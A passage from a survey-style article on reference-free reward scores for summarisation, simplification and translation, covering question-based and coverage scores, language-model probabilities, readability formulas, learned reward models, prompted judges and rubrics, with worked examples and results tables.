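Because every answer is a name, the method hardly tests what happened to the people and places named. A summary that says "Zac Goldsmith will not run for mayor of London" still leads the question-answering model to answer "Zac Goldsmith". The method also gives a minor character in the last paragraph the same weight as the main one, and a short summary can't mention them all. The summariser that Scialom and colleagues started from had an average F1 of only 15 out of 100. The method also doesn't check what the summary adds, so an invented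 sentence lowers the score only if it misleads the question-answering model.

Ito and colleagues describe later versions that address this by taking questions from the output, or from both texts. Questions from the source reveal omissions, and questions from the output can reveal unsupported additions. Both depend on good questions and a good question-answering model, and both are slow. Because training calls the scorer so many times, Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023) ruled out question-based scores as training signals in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*.

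### Blanks in the source

A scorer can blank out important words in the article and test whether the summary helps a model to restore them. In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2020) preferred this to asking questions because questions were still difficult to generate and it was unclear how many to ask.

Laban and colleagues' method picks the 15 words in the article with the highest tf-idf score, a standard measure that is high for words frequent in one document but rare in others. It blanks out every occurrence of these words. A version of BERT, a language model that Google originally trained to fill in missing words, then reads the summary followed by the blanked article and predicts each missing word. They had no summaries to train this model with, so they used the first 50 words of each article instead.

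The score is a simple fraction:

raw coverage = blanks filled correctly / all blanks

Some blanks are easy to fill without a summary. If the word "Chile" is visible in the article, "Santiago" is a good guess for a blank near the word "capital". The final score therefore subtracts what the model can restore when the summary is empty:

normalised coverage = raw coverage with the summary − raw coverage with no summary

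Laban and colleagues calculated both figures for three sets of human-written news summaries and for article openings of similar length:

| Text given to the model | Average length in words | Raw coverage | Normalised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.334 | 0 |
| Headlines | 9.6 | 0.478 | 0.144 |
| First 10 words of the article | 10 | 0.428 | 0.094 |
| Human summaries, Newsroom dataset | 23.4 | 0.525 | 0.191 |
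| First 24 words of the article | 24 | 0.537 | 0.203 |
| Human summaries, CNN/DailyMail | 45.8 | 0.726 | 0.392 |
| First 46 words of the article | 46 | 0.649 | 0.315 |

With no summary, the model restores about a third of the blanks (0.334). With the CNN/DailyMail summaries it restores 0.726, a gain, or normalised coverage, of 0.392. The first 46 words of the article have a normalised coverage of only 0.315. This is encouraging because a score that only detected copied words should have been higher for the opening, which has the article's exact wording and is the kind of text the model was trained on. At around 24 words, however, the opening did slightly better than human summaries of similar length.

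Length also has a large effect on raw coverage, which had a correlation of 0.56 with the number of words in the summary across the three datasets. Comparisons are only fair between summaries of similar length, and Laban and colleagues trained separate summarisers with limits of about 10, 24 and 45 words.

The subtraction makes the figures easier to interpret but doesn't affect training. The self-critical loss that Laban and colleagues used depends on the difference between the rewards for a greedy summary and a sampled summary of the same article, so subtracting the same number from both rewards cancels out.

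Coverage tests more than names, since the blanks can include words such as "protests", but it doesn't test how the words fit together. A list of the 15 missing words might be enough to fill nearly all the blanks, and a summary that reverses who did what to whom could score as well as a correct one. As with questions from the source, false additions lower the score only by taking up space.

### The probability of the text alone

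A list of keywords is not good English, so the Summary Loop combines coverage with a fluency score. This comes from a language model, GPT-2, which Laban and colleagues trained further on news and then froze. Their formula is

fluency = 1 − (LM(S) − low) / (high − low)

The formula only works if LM(S) is the summary's log-perplexity, which is the average log-probability per token with its sign reversed. The paper instead describes LM(S) as the summary's log-probability. Predictable text has a low log-perplexity. "Low" is an ideal value and "high" is the value at which the score reaches zero. Suppose these are 2 and 7, and the typical token of a summary has a probability of 0.03. Its log-perplexity is −ln 0.03 = 3.5, and its fluency is 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.7.

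Laban and colleagues' score measures how ordinary the wording is, which overlaps with fluency but also gives lower scores to compressed styles and unusual topics. In their examples, the headline "Carlos Ghosn will appear in public for the first time since his arrest" gets 0.75, while one about the football club Monaco recruiting "giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap" gets 0.16. Journalists wrote both, and a football fan would easily understand the second.

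The total reward is

5 × normalised coverage + 1 × fluency

apart from some fixed penalties for bad habits such as repetition. The human summaries in the CNN/DailyMail test set have a coverage of 0.392 and a fluency of 0.612, for a total of 5 × 0.392 + 0.612 = 2.57. The first three sentences of the article, copied out, have 0.421 and 0.656, for a total of 2.76. They are also longer, at 84 words on average against 58.5, which again shows why the length limit matters.

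Because coverage is multiplied by 5, a modest gain in coverage can outweigh a large loss of fluency. One of the paper's examples is an article about Chile's president, who had cancelled two international summits because of protests. The 10-word summariser wrote "Pinera cancelled the APEC summit at Santiago", which had a coverage of 0.22. The 24-word summariser's version began "Pinera said Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit", and its coverage was 0.33. That difference adds 5 × 0.11 = 0.55 to the total score. The muddled version would score lower overall only if it lost more than 0.55 in fluency, which is nearly the whole fluency gap between the Ghosn headline and the Monaco one.

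In the ratings that Scialom and colleagues used, probability under BERT had a correlation of 0.21 with readability and 0.08 with relevance. The weaker correlation with relevance is to be expected, since the score is computed without the source. But it is even lower than the correlation of 0.77 between the two ratings would suggest (0.21 × 0.77 = 0.16), possibly because the most predictable sentences leave out specific facts.

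One improvement is to compare the output with the source, so that a text about an unusual subject doesn't lose marks for its subject. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, did this for a system that rewrites news in simpler English:

fluency = 1 − (average log-probability of source − average log-probability of output) / 1.3

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the source averages −3.0 per token and the output −3.65, the score is 1 − 0.65/1.3 = 0.5. An output at least as probable as the source gets full marks. They picked 1.3 because it gave professional rewrites of news articles an average of 0.9. The comparison is still only between two probabilities, however. If an output is about a completely different event, but in equally ordinary English, it also gets full marks.

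### The probability of the text given its source

A language model can score a text by calculating its probability given the source. The score then reflects the text's content, because providing the source makes names that appear in it more probable and other names less probable.

In translation, this requires a model that can itself translate. Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, trained one on 99.8 million pairs of sentences in 39 languages, without any ratings of translation quality. It doesn't generate a translation of its own when it scores. It goes through the existing translation token by token and records how probable each token is, given the source and the tokens before it. The score, Prism-src, is the average:

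Prism-src = (1/N) × [log p(first token) + log p(second token) + … + log p(last token)]

where N is the number of tokens. The model can also read a human translation in place of the source, and the paper's worked example does this. The model reads "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid" and scores several versions of it:

| Version | Average log-probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence | −0.13 | 100.0 |
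| "Jason attended the University of Madrid." | −0.57 | 41.1 |
| "Jason went to school at the University of Berlin." | −1.06 | 78.3 |
| "Jason went school at University of Madrid." | −1.43 | 35.5 |

BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, scores the false sentence about Berlin well above the correct paraphrase. The probability score ranks the paraphrase higher. Nearly all of the difference in probability score comes from the token "Berlin", which has a log-probability of −10.34, or about one chance in 31,000.

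Averaging weakens this effect in longer texts. The sentence about Berlin has only 11 tokens. If the same error appeared in a text of 60 tokens, and the other 59 averaged −0.13 as in a perfect copy, the text would score about −0.30, which is better than the −0.57 for the harmless paraphrase. A summary of several sentences could therefore contain a serious error and still score higher than a correct summary that uses different wording from the source.

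Thompson and Post also noticed that their model penalised missing information less than added information. This happens because a missing word has no probability to lower the average. When they had a human translation, they corrected for this by also scoring the human translation given the output. Prism-src scores only the output given the source, so it keeps the weakness.

Prism-src significantly outperformed every quality-estimation system entered in a 2019 competition, for every language pair, but it was less accurate than the version that uses human translations. Thompson and Post found that, when given a human translation, their model could rank systems that translated much better than it did. It's less clear that a model can do this without one. Ito and colleagues list this dependence on a good model as the main limitation of such scores, but also cite evidence that a model can correctly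 rank translation systems that outperform it on average.

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, applied the same principle to other tasks, including summarisation. BART is a model that reads one text and writes another, and its original training was to repair damaged text. The score is the log-probability that BART gives to one text after reading another, and the choice of texts determines what it measures:

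| BART reads | BART scores | Intended to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Output | Faithfulness, and also fluency and coherence |
| Reference | Output | Precision |
| Output | Reference | Recall |

Only the first row is reference-free. Yuan and colleagues write the score as an equally weighted sum over tokens, while *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes it as an average. The difference matters if outputs vary in length. If each token has a log-probability of −0.5, a 20-token summary has a sum of −10 and a 40-token summary has a sum of −20, although both average −0.5.

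Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of weighting tokens, and none did better than equal weights, even though "the" seems to deserve less weight than "Berlin". They tried ignoring very common words, giving more weight to rare ones, and weighting each token by its probability without the other text.

The BARTScore paper also tested a ready-made version of BART with further training on CNN/DailyMail summaries, and another that was then trained on paraphrases for the paper. Both can still score a text without a reference, but they learned from references during training. Together, the forms of BARTScore beat the best existing scores in 16 of 22 tests of agreement with human judgement, although some of those tests used the forms that need a reference.

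The first row of the table shows a basic difficulty with measuring both faithfulness and fluency in one number, since a drop might mean a false name or just an unusual phrase. The coverage score subtracts what the model could do without the summary, but BARTScore doesn't subtract the probability BART would give the text without the source, so a smooth, generic sentence can score well mostly because it is smooth. Even so, BARTScore is quick to compute, and Chern and colleagues trained summarisers using the version that scores a summary against its source.

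### Readability formulas and common words

Systems that simplify text need a score for something more specific, which is whether the output is easier to read than the source. The usual choice is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which researchers derived for US Navy personnel in 1975. It estimates the American school grade needed to understand a text. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, give the formula as

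grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a grade of 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 9.9. Putting a full stop in the middle of every sentence lowers the first term to 3.9 and the grade to 6.0. The formula doesn't check whether the two halves are sentences, the words are in a sensible order or the text is about the same thing as the source. In *Keep it Simple*, a version of the system trained without the fluency score produced "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". Ito and colleagues warn that such formulas can mislead even when researchers use them only for evaluation.

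*Keep it Simple* doesn't reward the lowest possible grade. It sets a target that depends on how hard the source is, based on 40,000 pairs of paragraphs from Newsela, a company whose editors rewrite news for different school grades. For sources between grades 4 and 12, the target is

target drop = 0.5 × grade of source − 1.9

The score is 1 if the output hits the target, and it falls to 0 as the drop moves away from it. For a source at grade 10, the target drop is 3.1 grades, so a drop of 1.55 scores 0.5. (The code printed in the paper has a sign the wrong way round and would give full marks to an unchanged text, but the description makes the intention clear.)

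A second score covers vocabulary. It relies on the fact that common words tend to be easier, and uses a logarithmic frequency scale from 0 to 8 on which "vigorous" is at 3.54 and "strong" at 5.23. The system takes the average frequency of the words that the rewrite added and subtracts the average for the words it removed. The difference, ΔZ, was positive in 91% of the Newsela pairs, with a median of 0.4, which became the target:

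word score = 1 − |ΔZ − 0.4| / 0.4, or 0 if this is negative

If the added words average 5.2 and the removed ones 4.9, ΔZ is 0.3 and the score is 0.75. A rewrite that only changed "vigorous" to "strong" would have a ΔZ of 1.69 and score 0, because it far overshoots the target. The score also doesn't measure whether the new word means the same as the old one, since "strong" and "weak" are both common.

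Neither simplicity score checks meaning, so *Keep it Simple* uses a version of the Summary Loop's coverage score for that. A simplified text should keep nearly everything, so this version blanks out all words except the very common ones, about 40% of the text. Newsela's rewrites have an average coverage of 0.76. To catch invented content, *Keep it Simple* also sets the whole reward to 0 if the output contains a named entity that the source doesn't. This rule would reject "Bolivia" as a replacement for "La Paz", but the developers found that new names were usually errors.

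The system multiplies its component scores, while the Summary Loop adds them. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 but a product of only 0.08, so a very bad score on one component is much harder to offset with good scores on the others. The system scores a text without a reference, but its targets for grade level, vocabulary and fluency come from Newsela's human rewrites.

More recent systems mostly aim at a particular group of readers. Qiu and colleagues trained models to answer patients' questions, with a reward that penalises distance from sixth-grade level and the share of words that appear on a list of 2,058 medical terms. There is no source text in this task, and both measures look only at the answer. (Accuracy often fell, as the answers became too simple.)

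Others have written rewards for language learners. *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition* (2025) trains a simplifier from difficult English sentences alone, without simple versions to imitate. Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, replaced general word frequency with official vocabulary lists for learners of English, Korean and Chinese, and a widely used unofficial list for Japanese. For a learner at a given level,

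vocabulary score = content words at or below the level / all content words

Names are excluded from the score, and words missing from the lists count as too hard. The reward is the output's score minus the source's. At A1, the beginners' level of the European framework for language learning (CEFR), the original English texts averaged 20.2% and rewrites by several large language models averaged 42.6%, so the average reward would be 0.224. Here too the subtraction makes no difference in training, because GRPO compares outputs for the same source.

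Repeating one easy sentence would give a perfect vocabulary score, so Jeong and colleagues added two other rewards. One uses an entailment model to compare each source sentence with the matching part of the output. This reward is 1 if each supports the other, 0.5 if only one supports the other, and 0 otherwise. The other reward uses a larger language model to rate how natural the output is.

Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a reading-level score alone. They trained a model to predict the CEFR level of Russian texts, using an existing program's predictions as the target. The model's average error was half a level. A simplifier then wrote up to seven versions of each passage. In the simplest variant of the method, the version closest to the middle of the target level became the better output in a DPO pair, and the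 one furthest away became the worse. The prompt told the simplifier to preserve the meaning, but they checked this only when evaluating the finished system, so a version that reached the right level by leaving out half the passage could still be chosen as the better output.

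## How are models taught or prompted to judge a text without a reference?

A person can usually judge a summary by reading it alongside the article, without another summary for comparison. Formulas for coverage or grade level measure only parts of that judgement, and the developer has to decide how much each part counts. Developers can instead use a model that scores overall quality. They can train it on people's ratings of earlier outputs or choices between outputs. More recently, they have also given large language models written instructions for judging.

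### Learning from 2,500 ratings

Böhm and colleagues trained their scorer on the same 2,500 news summaries that they had used to test ROUGE. BERT converts the article and the summary each into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. It can read only 512 tokens at once, so it reads a longer article through a window that moves 128 tokens at a time. A small neural network with one hidden layer takes both embeddings and outputs a single number, the reward. Böhm and colleagues trained only this network and left BERT unchanged, partly because 2,500 summaries are very few for a model of BERT's size.

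They trained one version by regression, where the network predicts each summary's average rating on the scale from −1 to 1 and training minimises the average squared error. Another version learned only from the order of the ratings. If A and B are summaries of the same article, with rewards r(A) and r(B), the estimated probability that people prefer A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

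Suppose summary A's reward is 1.2 and summary B's is 0.4. The exponentials are 3.32 and 1.49, so the predicted probability that raters prefer A is 3.32 / 4.81 = 0.69. If the raters preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If they preferred B, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training lowers A's reward relative to B's. Only the difference of 0.8 matters, so rewards of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same probability. Five summaries of one article make ten pairs, so the 500 articles provide up to 5,000 pairs.

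When a scorer is used to train a generator, ranking texts correctly matters more than predicting their exact ratings. Suppose people rated two summaries 0.6 and 0.4. A scorer that predicts 0.45 and 0.55 has a squared error of about 0.02 on each, but training on its scores would make the generator more likely to produce the worse summary. A scorer that predicts 1.0 and 0.8 has a squared error of 0.16 on each, but it would make the better summary more likely. The first scorer has the lower regression loss, even though the second has the lower preference loss.

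The table compares the learned scorers with two that need a reference. As before, a summary counts as "good" if its average rating is at least 0.5 and it ranks in the top two of its group of five.

| Scorer | Uses a reference? | Rank correlation with ratings | Marked as good and really good | Good summaries found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.290 | 39.2% | 42.8% |
| Similarity of BERT embeddings | Yes | 0.312 | 44.0% | 48.4% |
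| Learned, older text encoder, preferences | No | 0.318 | 48.1% | 52.4% |
| Learned, BERT, regression | No | 0.487 | 54.4% | 59.7% |
| Learned, BERT, preferences | No | 0.505 | 55.6% | 60.8% |

The best scorer reached a correlation of 0.505 on held-out summaries without seeing a reference, but 44% of the summaries it marked as good weren't. Much of the improvement came from BERT. With an older encoder, the same ratings and loss gave a correlation of only 0.318, hardly better than ROUGE. The ratings taught the network which features of a text people like, but the network relied on BERT to represent those features.

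Böhm and colleagues argue that a good reward need not be a good evaluation metric. A metric has to rank summaries at every level of quality and should work across summary types and genres, whereas a reward can specialise in one task and mainly has to tell the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones. This distinction is reasonable but holds less well for later training methods. GRPO uses every difference in quality within a group of outputs, even that between a bad summary and a very bad one. As the generator improves, its outputs also become more alike in quality, so the scorer has to detect smaller differences than those it learned from.

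### Quality estimation in translation

Human ratings are more plentiful in translation, where WMT, an annual conference that runs machine translation competitions, collects new ones every year. Ito and colleagues note that this is why learned scorers are common there.

COMET is a well-known scorer of this type, and COMET-QE is its reference-free version. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) explains that COMET uses a multilingual model to convert the source, the translation and a human reference into embeddings, then combines them to predict the rating a person would give the translation. COMET-QE has the same design but combines only the source and the translation. Its task is harder because it has to compare meanings across two languages, whereas COMET can also compare the translation with a reference in the same language.

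WMT's 2025 competition for scorers shows how much a reference helps. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers with human ratings in 14 language pairs that had professional reference translations. In the table, the "systems" column measures how well a scorer ranked whole translation systems, and the "segments" column measures how often it ordered two translations of the same passage as the human raters did.

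| Scorer | Uses a reference? | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF, overlap of letter sequences | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| TASER, a prompted reasoning model | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1 with a standard prompt | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
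| Sentinel, which sees only the translation | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |

COMETKiwi22, a later scorer of the same kind as COMET-QE, did much worse than COMET22. The two learned from the same ratings but started from different language models, so the reference doesn't explain the whole gap. MetricX-25 allows a cleaner comparison because its versions differ only in whether their training examples included the source, the reference or both (Juraska et al., 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*). Here the reference added 0.046 for systems and 0.015 for segments.

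Accuracy on individual segments matters most for rewards, because training compares outputs for the same source. GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems but did worse on segments than chrF, which only counts character sequences shared with a reference.

The Sentinel row is the most troubling because Sentinel beat COMETKiwi22 in both columns without seeing the source or the reference. Its developers hid both so that it could expose tests that are too easy. A scorer can apparently predict a fair share of human ratings from the translation alone. Agreement with raters at this level is therefore no evidence that a scorer checks the meaning, though this doesn't prove that COMETKiwi22 ignores the source. The test was also unusually hard, as the organisers had selected long passages for their difficulty.

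The order changed in 2026, when reference-free language models came out on top. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduce results for eight language directions:

| Scorer | Uses a reference? | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
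| COMETKiwi22 | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The segment figures can't be compared with those of 2025 because the organisers switched to a measure based on correlation. COMET22 still beat COMETKiwi22 by a wide margin, so references continued to help the older trained scorers.

The references had also changed. WMT (2026) announced that they would be corrected machine translations or synthetic texts instead of professional translations written from scratch. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) describe in *In the Blind* how they made many of them. Seven models translated each document, reference-free scorers rated the results, a program picked one translation, and GPT-5.5 corrected it where necessary. Human raters later scored some of these references up to 17 points lower than the strongest competing systems on a 100-point scale. Poorer references and better language models both favour the reference-free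 judges, and the 2026 results can't separate the two effects.

Kanojia and colleagues also found that the reference-free scorers ranked fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations. They fixed this in their own work with a language detector that lowered the score of any translation that appeared to be in the wrong language. A developer who used the same scorers as rewards would need a similar check.

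### Reward models trained on choices

Böhm and colleagues' preference loss needs only the order of the texts, so raters can pick the one they prefer instead of giving scores. This forces a choice even from raters who would score nearly everything highly, and choices are easier to collect than scores.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Raters saw four outputs for the same text and chose the best. The reward model was a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. For summarisation, it learned from about 60,000 of these comparisons. The formula is the one above, with four exponentials in the denominator instead of two. If the four rewards are 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the probability that raters choose the first output is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49 + 1.49 + 1) = 0.45.

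Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, returned to pairs for summaries of Reddit posts. Their loss is

L = −log σ(r(preferred summary) − r(other summary))

This is the same preference loss written differently, since σ(0.8) = 0.69. Stiennon and colleagues' work differed from Böhm and colleagues' mainly in scale and in how much of the model was trained. They collected about 65,000 comparisons, started with a language model that could already summarise, and trained the whole model instead of a small network on top of a frozen one.

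For the 2020 study, the team also trained the raters and stayed in close contact with them. The summarisers in the 2019 study had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that raters were using simple rules of thumb to choose. Favouring copied sentences would make some sense, since copying is a safe way to avoid factual errors, but it wasn't quite what the researchers wanted. In the 2020 study, raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Even a reward model that matched every rater perfectly would therefore be learning from choices on which careful people often disagree.

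### Prompting a judge

A developer can use a language model as a judge without collecting new ratings. The developer gives it the source, the output and some criteria, and it writes a score. According to Ito and colleagues, two advantages are that changing the prompt adapts the judge to another task or criterion, and that the judge can explain its score.

In *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge translations without a reference. The model wrote a brief justification and a whole-number score from 1 to 5 for translation quality, and did the same for how well the translation followed instructions, such as a request for a formal tone. They used the scores to evaluate a finished system and counted 4 or higher as a pass.

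Such a coarse scale causes problems in training. If all eight translations in a GRPO group get a 4, their advantages are all zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. If seven get a 4 and one gets a 5, the mean is 4.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The translation with the 5 gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, even if the judge would have given that translation a 4 on another run.

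A developer can get finer scores by running the judge repeatedly and averaging the results, or by averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If it assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4. The judge can also score separate qualities before giving an overall score, but the extra scores don't help if it misses the errors. One entry in the 2025 competition had Google's Gemma 3 write seven scores from 0 to 10, for aspects such as accuracy and fluency, and then an overall score from 0 to 100. It reached only 0.467 on segments, below even Sentinel.

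A judge's scores can vary less between runs than human scores vary between annotators. The Tencent team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English, and ran their own judge, TransRubric, ten times on each. The ten human scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100, compared with 3.3 for the ten runs. The lower figure doesn't show that TransRubric is more accurate, because a judge that gave a translation the same wrong score every time would have a standard deviation of zero.

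Accuracy is a better test, and the difference there was much smaller. Experts revised the human scores and averaged them to produce a standard. TransRubric ordered pairs of translations as the standard did in 59.9% of cases, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator and 61.3% for the best one. Random guessing would get about 50%. The translations may have been close in quality, but these results still show that a single judgement of one pair is unreliable, whether a person or a model makes it.

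### Checklists and rubrics

A rubric replaces the general question of how good a text is with more specific ones. In the system that Gunjal and colleagues built for medical answers, each item in the rubric is a requirement with a weight. A language model marks the item 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is

r = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

Such a rubric could work as follows for the article about Zac Goldsmith. The items and weights are made up, but the two outputs are the ones from 2020. The first is "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", and the second begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London".

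| Rubric item | Weight | "Zac Goldsmith …" | "UKIP leader …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Zac Goldsmith as the winner of the vote | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes clear that he is a candidate and not the mayor | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the London mayoralty | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Is clear and grammatical | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The false summary gets (0.7 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.33. With equal weights it would get 0.50, so the choice of weights matters, as does the choice of items. Nothing in this rubric would penalise "UKIP leader" if the rest of the sentence were correct, because whoever wrote the items didn't think of that error. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark, which leaves the weighting to the judge.

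Translation evaluators have a tradition of listing errors instead of requirements. Under a protocol called MQM, raters mark each error and its severity. According to Lavie and colleagues, a minor error generally lowers the score by 1 point and a major one by 5. In their example, the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" (we don't speak Italian) is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" If a rater counts the wrong person and the wrong language as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor one, the score is −5 − 5 − 1 = −11. The same errors would lower the score by 11 points in a text of any length. This is an advantage over average log-probability, in which one false word has less effect the longer the text is.

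TransRubric applies similar principles with a language model as the judge. The model checks a translation for problems of completeness, accuracy, terminology and compliance with instructions, notes the severity of each, and gives a score from 0 to 100, with or without a reference. The Tencent team used it to evaluate their translation systems, and they can also use the list of problems to see what to fix.

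It is less clear that the rubric improves the score itself. On the 2026 WMT data, TransRubric with Gemini 3.6 Flash as its judge scored 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems, while the competition's own entry with the same model scored 0.736 and 0.924. Rubrics clearly helped in Gunjal and colleagues' medical training runs, even without a reference, but the test was itself made of checklists. A weaker judge may benefit more from instructions on what to look for, and medical questions may have more specific requirements than translations do.

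### What raters miss

A trained scorer can only learn what its raters noticed. The crowd workers behind Böhm and colleagues' data rated fluency, redundancy and overall quality, but did not rate faithfulness separately. A worker who read the article carefully could lower the overall rating for a false name, but one who skimmed it would probably miss the name and notice only clumsy or repeated sentences. The scorer could not distinguish a careful worker's ratings from a skimmer's.

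*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) compared people's overall scores for language-model outputs with separate annotations of specific errors, such as repetition, irrelevance and false statements. The overall scores reflected many of these errors but gave too little weight to factual ones. The researchers also had models write more or less assertively, and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people reported, as readers tended to trust confident answers. Asking people directly about accuracy therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, and a reward model trained on their answers may learn to favour a confident tone. The researchers found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes outputs more assertive.

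*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) points out that human raters differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency. In some of its tasks, language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but both levels of agreement were low, so matching human raters is not always a high standard.

Errors that most raters miss are a bigger problem than random disagreement. Random disagreement mostly averages out over thousands of ratings, and a rater's leniency cancels in the preference loss if the same person rated both texts. But when most raters miss the same errors, more ratings of the same kind only train the scorer to miss them more reliably. Protocols such as MQM require raters to mark each error, which directs their attention to accuracy, but the annotations take longer and cost more.

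Scorers that learn without human ratings have other blind spots. Ito and colleagues describe some that are trained with references as good examples and damaged copies of them as bad ones. A scorer trained on copies with dropped words learns to detect missing words but may never learn to detect a wrong name. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that scorers built on translation or summarisation models favour machine-written text because they learned from the same data as the systems they score. They found less of this bias in COMET-QE and suggest this is because it was trained on human ratings. Many prompted judges learn human preferences less directly, through the feedback used to train them. Prompted judges also have biases of their own, such as giving longer answers higher marks.

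## Do these rewards produce more readable and more relevant text?

A scorer that agrees with human raters on existing summaries may still work poorly as a training reward, because training leads the generator to write texts unlike those the scorer was tested on. The direct test is to train a generator on the reward and have people judge its output. Most such evidence dates from 2019 to 2021. In the most detailed study, a reward based largely on reference-free scores made news summaries more relevant, but no easier to read than those of a generator trained only by imitation.

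### Summaries trained on questions

Scialom and colleagues picked 50 articles at random from the CNN/DailyMail test set and had three English speakers rate eight summaries of each on a scale from 1 to 10. One summary was the human reference, one came from a baseline trained by imitation, and six came from generators that started as copies of the baseline and were then trained on a reward. In the table, "questions" refers to the two scores based on whether a model can answer questions about the article from the summary.

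| Training | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (the baseline) | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Questions and ROUGE-L, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Questions and ROUGE-L, weights fitted to human ratings | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, plus social media posts without summaries | 6.60 | 6.26 |
| Fitted weights, plus validation articles without summaries | 6.40 | 6.75 |
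| Fitted weights, plus test articles without summaries | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human reference | 7.27 | 7.40 |

With the fitted weights, relevance rose by 0.39 over the baseline, about a quarter of the distance to the human references. Readability fell by 0.11, which was not statistically significant, and the reward improved it only in comparison with the generator trained on ROUGE. Readability had little room to improve because imitation alone had already brought it within 0.20 of the human summaries.

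The ROUGE-trained generator had the highest ROUGE-L score, 41.6 against 37.4 for the baseline, but its summaries often began sensibly and then ran on into meaningless text. The comparison may be unfair to ROUGE. The imitation loss had half the weight in the runs with questions, but Scialom and colleagues don't state its weight in the ROUGE run. If it was 0.0016, as in Paulus and colleagues' earlier work with ROUGE, imitation would have done much less to keep the prose natural. However, a ROUGE reward doesn't always ruin a summariser's prose. Raters in the earlier study preferred Paulus and colleagues' mixture of ROUGE and imitation to pure imitation on both readability and relevance, so a low imitation weight wouldn't fully explain the meaningless text.

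The reward formula was also a poor guide to readability. With its components on a scale from 0 to 100, the total is almost the same for the generators trained with equal weights (136.43) and fitted weights (136.40), but raters scored their readability a full point apart. The total is 132.9 for the baseline and 130.6 for the ROUGE-trained generator. This drop of 2.3 is smaller than the gain of 3.5 from training with the fitted weights, even though readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 with ROUGE training.

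The runs with extra texts come closest to a purely reference-free reward, because the question scores were the only reward for half of their training texts. Adding validation articles raised relevance from 6.21 to 6.75 but lowered readability from 6.96 to 6.40, and both changes were significant. Adding social media posts also lowered readability and left relevance about the same. Only the run with test articles had high relevance without a significant loss of readability.

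That run had an unusual advantage because the generator trained on the same articles it later summarised for the raters. The training didn't use the human summaries of those articles, so a newspaper could do the same with its own archive. But the result doesn't show how well the generator would summarise new articles. The run with validation articles is better evidence of that.

None of these runs tests a reference-free reward on its own, because every run that used a question-based reward also used ROUGE-L and the imitation loss. No one rated faithfulness either, and a summary can score well on relevance even if it confuses who did what.

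### Summaries trained on learned ratings

Böhm and colleagues tested the reward they had learned from ratings of 2,500 summaries. Their raters gave each new summary a single overall mark from 1 to 3, so the results don't separate readability from relevance.

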